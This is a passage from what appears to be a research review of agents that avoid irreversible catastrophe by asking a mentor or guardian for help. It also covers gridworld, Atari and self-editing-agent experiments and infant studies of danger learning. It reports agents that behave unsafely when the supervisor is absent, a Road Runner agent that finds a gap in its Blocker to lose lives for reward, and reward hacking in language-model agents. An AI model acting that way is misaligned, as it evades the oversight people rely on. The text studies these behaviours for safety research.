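Kosoy's agent can learn what the advisor does in each state because there are finitely many states. A robot that never sees exactly the same situation twice has to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to an old one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that does this. In each round, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is its overall chance of survival. The agent never observes these probabilities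 and learns only what a mentor would do in the situations where it asks for help.

They assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. If $\mu_t(x, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$ in round $t$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action there, then for all situations $x$ and $x'$

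$$\big|\, \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x')) \,\big| \;\le\; L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $L$ is a constant. Plaut and his co-authors prove that this assumption is not enough. If the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would.

The proof divides the range of possible situations into sections, each with its own safe action. With 10,000 sections and $L=1$, a wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But an agent that has asked the guardian in only a few sections must guess in the rest, and will be wrong about half the time. Its chance of surviving a million rounds is about 1 in 270,000.

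To rule this out, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Formally, either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and situations are drawn from distributions that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions are standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.

The 2024 paper deals only with survival and leaves open whether an agent can also earn a high reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can under similar assumptions. The agent predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning algorithm, which it trains by asking the mentor at random times. The agent also asks when a situation is unfamiliar. Before taking a predicted action, it compares its current situation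 with the unfamiliar ones in which the mentor took that same action. If even the most similar one is too different, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.

The learning algorithm limits how often the agent chooses wrongly, and the similarity test limits the harm from each wrong choice. If the agent makes 50 wrong choices and each adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, together they add at most 0.05. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with this guarantee also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor would have from the same starting point, even when some errors are irreversible.

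Over $T$ steps, both the average loss and the fraction of steps in which the agent asks shrink roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they fall to 1 per cent after $10^8$ steps if $n$ is 1, and after $10^{44}$ steps if $n$ is 10.

Local generalization is hardest to defend for changes to a program, where a one-character difference can decide whether the program runs or crashes. Plaut and colleagues answer a similar objection about medical images by saying that a suitable description would place two cases far apart if their risks differed sharply. The agent needs a reliable way to tell that a situation is unfamiliar, though it doesn't need the description itself. For program edits, this means recognising when a small edit greatly changes the program's behaviour.

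| Agent | Environments covered | Reward it approaches | Do earlier fatal mistakes count? | Rate for reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | All computable ones | At least the mentor's, from the present position | No | None |
| Pessimistic agent | A countable class, which can include all computable ones | At least the mentor's, from the present position | No, but a separate theorem limits the risk of causing new events | None |
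| Delegating agent (Kosoy) | A finite list with finitely many states | The best possible, from the start | Yes | $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ |
| Asking agent (2025) | Infinitely many states, with local generalization and a learnable mentor | The mentor's, from the start | Yes | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ |

All four models keep the agent's learning rule outside the environment. An anvil can put the agent in a state where its actions no longer matter, as in a successor hypothesis, but it can't corrupt the rule that decides when to ask for help. A real machine could damage that rule and stop asking when it most needed help.

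### What the agent learns from a veto

When a guardian blocks an action, the agent observes only the block, not what the action would have done. How much the agent can infer about the danger from the block depends on how often the guardian blocks harmless actions.

Suppose a guardian blocks 99 per cent of fatal changes and 5 per cent of harmless ones. One veto then multiplies the odds that a change is fatal by about 20. Starting odds of 1 to 1,024 rise to about 1 to 52, well below the 1 to 5 that deters AIXI in the anvil example. If the guardian blocks only 0.1 per cent of harmless changes, one veto raises the same starting odds to roughly even, and AIXI leaves the anvil alone. Repeating the proposal adds little evidence, because a consistent guardian will give the same answer for the same reason.

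This calculation also assumes that the agent connects vetoes with danger. A program in which the guardian dislikes heavy objects near computers predicts the same vetoes. If that program has most of the weight, the agent expects the anvil to be harmless once the guardian leaves the room, as an agent trained by punishment would. A mentor who acts in the agent's place leaves a similar gap, because the agent never sees the results of actions the mentor avoids.

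The agent can get the missing data from supervised, reversible changes. The guardian might choose a small edit to the agent's program, run the edited program for ten cycles, then reload the backup, keeping the results on another machine. Suppose such an edit has a 90 per cent chance of making the agent fail under one hypothesis and a 10 per cent chance under a rival. Each failure then multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by nine. If those odds start at 1 to 1,024, three failures raise the first hypothesis's probability to about 42 per cent, well above the 1/6 that deters AIXI.

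In each of these trials, the damage ends after ten cycles, so the agent may learn that damage to its program is always temporary. To correct this, it also needs to see machines that break and have no backup, or to learn that the damage ends because of the backup.

### When the guardian can leave

V_V's proposal depends on the agent having "learned enough", which means something different for each of these agents. Mentee stops deferring when it expects to learn little more from its mentor. But a mentor who never touches the anvil may have nothing left to teach while Mentee is still wrong about the anvil. Kosoy's agent stops when its preferred action is safe under every hypothesis it still considers, which is much closer to what V_V wanted. However long it has been learning, the asking agent acts alone in familiar situations and needs help in new ones.

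Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest a stricter standard in a remark about parents. A child's beliefs should become accurate enough that, for the rest of her life, she never mistakes a deadly unknown for a safe one. None of their theorems shows that an agent has met this standard.

For most of these agents, the theorems show that requests for help become rarer, but not that they stop by any particular time. If the asking agent's situations have one dimension, it makes about 30,000 requests over a million steps and about a million over 100 million steps, again ignoring constants. The guardian is needed less often but must remain available. Kosoy's bound does limit the total number of delegations over an infinite future, with high probability, but the agent can't tell which one will be the last.

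The guardian also has to be safe. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million steps, and an agent that matches it perfectly does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that it may be better to avoid applications in which no mentor is almost always safe.

An agent can nevertheless earn more reward than its guardian. Suppose Kosoy's advisor picks at random among ten safe software modules, one of which gives a reward of 1 per cycle while the others give nothing. An agent that always delegated would average 0.1, but Kosoy's agent learns to pick the best module, and its average approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter prove a similar result for a mentor who flips a fair coin between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5. However high $\beta$ is, their agent chooses the better action more than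 half the time in the long run. The asking agent can't improve on its mentor in this way, because it never uses the rewards to choose its actions.

In both examples, the guardian already takes the better action some of the time, and the agent only learns to take it more often. Kosoy's agent will almost certainly not make a self-modification that the guardian would never try, and Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply if that modification is the only optimal action. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make such a modification either. Mentee might try it, but with no more protection than AIXI has.

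## Experiments with artificial agents and studies of infants

Nobody can run AIXI, so no experiment can measure how much weight the Solomonoff prior gives to the hypothesis that an anvil is fatal. Researchers have instead studied learners that have limited memory and computing time and predict by other methods. These studies can show whether such learners survive permanent dangers when they have some built-in caution, some protection, or both, and how each of these fails in practice. The artificial agents faced a milder problem than the anvil, because their "deaths" ended only one round of a game or one version of a program.

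### An action that changes the agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds, one of which tests self-modification. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a piece of gold, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point per step. A flask of whisky worth 5 points is in the way. If the agent drinks it, its exploration rate (the fraction of actions it picks at random) rises to 0.9, and it has great trouble reaching the gold.

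They trained two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning program of the time. Suppose the agent takes an action in some state, receives the reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. The two versions then adjust their estimate of the action's value towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } \; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } \; r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Q-learning estimates values as if the agent will take the best action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky, and the Sarsa agent learned to walk around it.

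A later version of the test shows roughly how large the error is. A six-step detour earns 44, while agents that drank averaged about 1. If the direct route is two steps shorter, a drinker who stayed in control would earn 50 + 5 − 4 = 51, and Q-learning values the whisky as if the drinker could stay in control. The "ignorant" agents that Everitt and colleagues described make the same mistake.

Rainbow's failure depended on how many steps it learned from at a time. Leike and colleagues set this to one, because with three it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The test also works only for agents with an exploration rate. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) removed this restriction with a version in which the whisky replaces 90 per cent of the agent's chosen actions with random ones.

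Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave the whisky test to agents built on two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions called the whisky an "item" worth 5 and did not mention its effect. Each agent played three rounds of three episodes, and Gallego repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Agents with fixed instructions still took the item in every episode of the last round. Other agents reviewed their results after each round and wrote rules for themselves. After one round, they avoided the item and scored about 44. Some of these agents also received a warning after each dangerous action, but those that received only rewards did equally well.

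Reward alone can therefore teach an agent to avoid a harmful self-modification, provided that the agent survives long enough to apply what it learned. Gallego's agents began every episode sober, and the whisky could not damage their written rules. An agent that drops an anvil on its computer does not get to start again, and the anvil can destroy what it has learned.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that four language models nearly solved the whisky test without training, with average scores from 43.8 to 47.9. These averages don't show that the models avoided the whisky. If the best route without whisky earns 44, as in Gallego's version, a model can average 47.9 only by sometimes taking the whisky and still reaching the gold.

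### Knowing about a danger and avoiding it

Another of the 2017 worlds is an island where a robot has to reach a goal without touching the water, which would break it. At every step, the agent receives its distance from the water. Leike and colleagues trained two programs, Rainbow and A2C, and both solved the task only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither used the distance reading, because nothing in their algorithms connected it to the choice of action. A designer who builds in knowledge of a danger therefore also has to make the agent use that knowledge when it chooses actions.

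Language models start with much more knowledge. Çağatan and Zhao gave the same four models only a text map, the symbol for the agent and the possible moves. On the island, they averaged between 43.7 and 46.0, near the estimated maximum of 45. Their training on human writing worked much like a prior built from other people's experience. But in a world with a lake of lava, all four had negative average scores. In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved up into a lava tile directly above it because it had wrongly calculated that it was in line with the safe gap.

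Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the island by reinforcement learning, and models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They mistook it for the goal, and the rewards reinforced the mistake, because a model that wanders for 50 steps without finding the goal gets a total reward of −50, while one that drowns after three steps gets −3. This is the same effect as in Martin and colleagues' proof that an agent whose rewards are all negative prefers death to continuing. One run of a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs of the same model did not.

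### When the supervisor is away

Bensinger predicted that an agent trained by punishment would learn that the punishments stop when the trainer leaves the room. One of the gridworlds tests this directly. A short route to the goal crosses a tile that reduces the agent's reward by 30, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Both 2017 programs learned to take the short route whenever the supervisor was absent.

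Gallego added a second signal, a warning whenever the agent stepped on the tile while the supervisor was absent, so stepping on it always brought either the penalty or a warning. After three rounds, the agents based on Gemini took the safe route in every episode. Those based on Claude were less consistent. Their scores, which counted the penalty even when the supervisor was absent, ranged across three random seeds from 17 (always taking the short route) to 41 (always taking the safe one).

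These warnings came from a monitor that kept watching while the supervisor was away, so they don't solve the problem of a guardian who leaves the agent unwatched. They also had to be reliable, since the score of the Claude-based agents fell from 41 to 17 when at least a fifth of harmless steps set off a false warning. In the whisky test, false warnings made no difference even at a rate of one half, but there the agents could learn from the reward alone.

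### A human guardian and its replacement

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a guardian that blocks actions. A person watched a deep reinforcement learning agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

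The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. An agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight by the person and then the Blocker, the agent caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, or about 100 deaths per million frames.

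The Road Runner agent could score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then replayed part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, a danger the Blocker did not detect. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no Blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

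A guardian's past record can therefore be a poor guide to its future reliability. This Blocker's errors were not independent, because the agent was searching for more reward and could find some where the Blocker's knowledge had a gap.

Saunders and colleagues also tested punishment without blocking. In Pong, they set the penalty for a catastrophe higher than anything the agent could gain from one, but the agent never stopped causing catastrophes because it kept forgetting to avoid them. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions. An agent that goes on learning can forget which actions are dangerous, so the Blocker had to stay in place permanently. AIXI would not forget in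 this way, because a hypothesis that its history has refuted never returns to the mixture.

The human labour needed to train a Blocker is roughly

$$C \;=\; t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person takes to judge one frame, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the person has to watch for each such example. For Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, which gives about four and a half hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Training a Blocker on an agent that was already this careful would have taken about 110 days. A cautious agent needs its guardian less often, but it also gives the guardian's replacement fewer examples to learn from.

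A person could prevent every catastrophe in these games at the last moment. Such a blocker would not help if an edit to a program caused a crash a week later. Later work has kept the basic arrangement. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent for training physical robots. The agent learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a person remains the last safeguard.

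### A program that edits its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is much closer to self-modification in V_V's sense. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Since such proofs are practically impossible to find, the Darwin version makes the change and tests the result.

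The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to solve programming tasks, and keeps every working version in an archive. In each iteration it does the following:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, with a preference for those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
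3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a collection of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to attempt a problem several times and choose the best solution.

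In this experiment, a fatal edit wastes one iteration. The archive works like the backup that a commenter on Soares's post proposed for his robot, and the initial test works like a guardian. The agent doesn't have to foresee which edits are fatal, so the experiment provides no evidence that it learns to.

The archive also protects against changes that are harmful but not fatal. When Zhang and colleagues made the system always build on its latest working version, it improved less, because one bad change made later improvements harder. But refusing every harmful change would have been a mistake, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents.

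Even in the comparison, the system discarded versions that could no longer edit code, so Zhang and colleagues never measured how long a self-editing program survives without any safeguard. Their agents also worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits. The agents could not change the language model or the rules of the archive, and those rules served as a safeguard.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two newer systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another newer system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results do not show how such systems would fare if an edit damaged the procedure meant to catch bad edits.

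### Infants at the edge of a drop

Both sides of the forum debate used people as an example. V_V thought that people avoid permanent harm through innate priors and tutoring. As an example of inborn knowledge, V_V said that people know, without having tried it, that cutting off a finger would be bad. When Bensinger remarked in *The Problem with AIXI* that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads, Cyan replied that his children would have been maimed or killed by that kind of mistake long ago if their parents had not watched them.

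Psychologists have studied one such danger, falling, in detail. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk (1960), in *The "Visual Cliff"*, placed 36 infants between 6 and 14 months old on a board across the middle of a sheet of strong glass. A patterned surface lay directly under the glass on one side and well below it on the other, so that there seemed to be a drop. Each infant's mother called from each side in turn. Of the 27 infants who left the board, all crawled onto the shallow side at least once and only three crawled onto the deep side.

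This avoidance may be learned rather than instinctive, because infants of that age have usually been crawling for some time. The evidence for inborn avoidance is stronger in animals that walk soon after birth. Chicks less than a day old stayed off the deep side. Gibson and Walk also noticed that some infants who avoided the drop still backed onto the deep side while turning towards their mothers, and would have fallen without the glass.

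Joseph Campos and his colleagues tried to separate age from experience. In *Cardiac Responses on the Visual Cliff in Prelocomotor Human Infants* (1970), they lowered infants between 44 and 115 days old onto the glass. The infants' hearts slowed on the deep side, which is normally a sign of interest, whereas fear would speed them up. The infants apparently saw a difference between the two sides, but the drop did not frighten them.

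Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian (1992), in *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, argued that infants become wary of drops through moving around. Among infants of the same age, those who could crawl, and those who could not yet crawl but had practised in a wheeled walker, were warier of the drop than those with neither experience. One infant whose orthopaedic condition delayed crawling showed no wariness until he began to move about. Among infants who had started crawling at different ages, 30 to 50 per cent avoided the deep side after 11 days of crawling, and 60 to 80 per cent after 41 days.

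However, Richards and Rader (1981) found in *Crawling-Onset Age Predicts Visual Cliff Avoidance in Infants* that the age at which infants began to crawl predicted their avoidance of the visual cliff, which suggests that maturation also plays a part.

What infants learn can also become useless when their bodies change. Kretch and Adolph (2013), in *Cliff or Step?*, used a real drop of adjustable height, with an experimenter ready to catch any infant who fell. Sixteen experienced 12-month-old crawlers refused to crawl over dangerous drops. Seventeen 12-month-olds who had recently begun to walk repeatedly stepped over the edge. Eighteen experienced 18-month-old walkers refused to walk over the edge and found other ways down.

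The new walkers were old enough to have learned about drops as crawlers, but the lesson did not carry over to walking. If the same happens to an artificial agent, a guardian who leaves once the agent is safe may have to come back after each upgrade.

Infants can learn by trial and error partly because most of their mistakes are harmless. Adolph and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, observed 12- to 19-month-old infants at play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour. Infants can fall this often on a carpet without serious harm, but at the top of a staircase a parent or a gate has to prevent even the first fall.

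For heights, the evidence favours Cyan's view over the idea that detailed knowledge of the danger is inborn. It is compatible with V_V's combination of innate priors and tutoring if the innate part is small, such as the ability to see depth and a readiness to learn from falls.

### Children who feel no pain

Another commenter, Peterdjones, suggested that the innate part is mostly a pain signal, which punishes people for small injuries and so trains most of them to avoid fatal ones. Bensinger answered that pain doesn't prevent behaviour such as texting while driving, which causes no pain until it is too late.

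A few people are born unable to feel pain. *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain* (Cox et al., 2006) describes six such children from three related families in northern Pakistan. They could feel touch, warmth and cold, and their intelligence was normal. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in their first years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Several had broken bones that nobody noticed until they limped or stopped using a limb. The researchers had first heard of a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms as a street performer. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

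If children were born knowing not to damage their bodies, these injuries would be hard to explain. Much of what seems to be inborn knowledge of danger, including V_V's example of the finger, may be learned early from pain, with little harm. Six cases are too few to show how much the lack of pain shortens life, and the researchers found these children through their injuries and family ties rather than by a survey. Even so, these children hurt themselves badly despite having parents and intact reasoning.

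The older children learned which events hurt other people, and some acted as if they were in pain after a football tackle. They had worked out a general rule from watching others, as AIXI might from watching machines break. AIXI would count the predicted loss of reward when choosing an action, but the children felt no pain that would make the rule matter to their choices.
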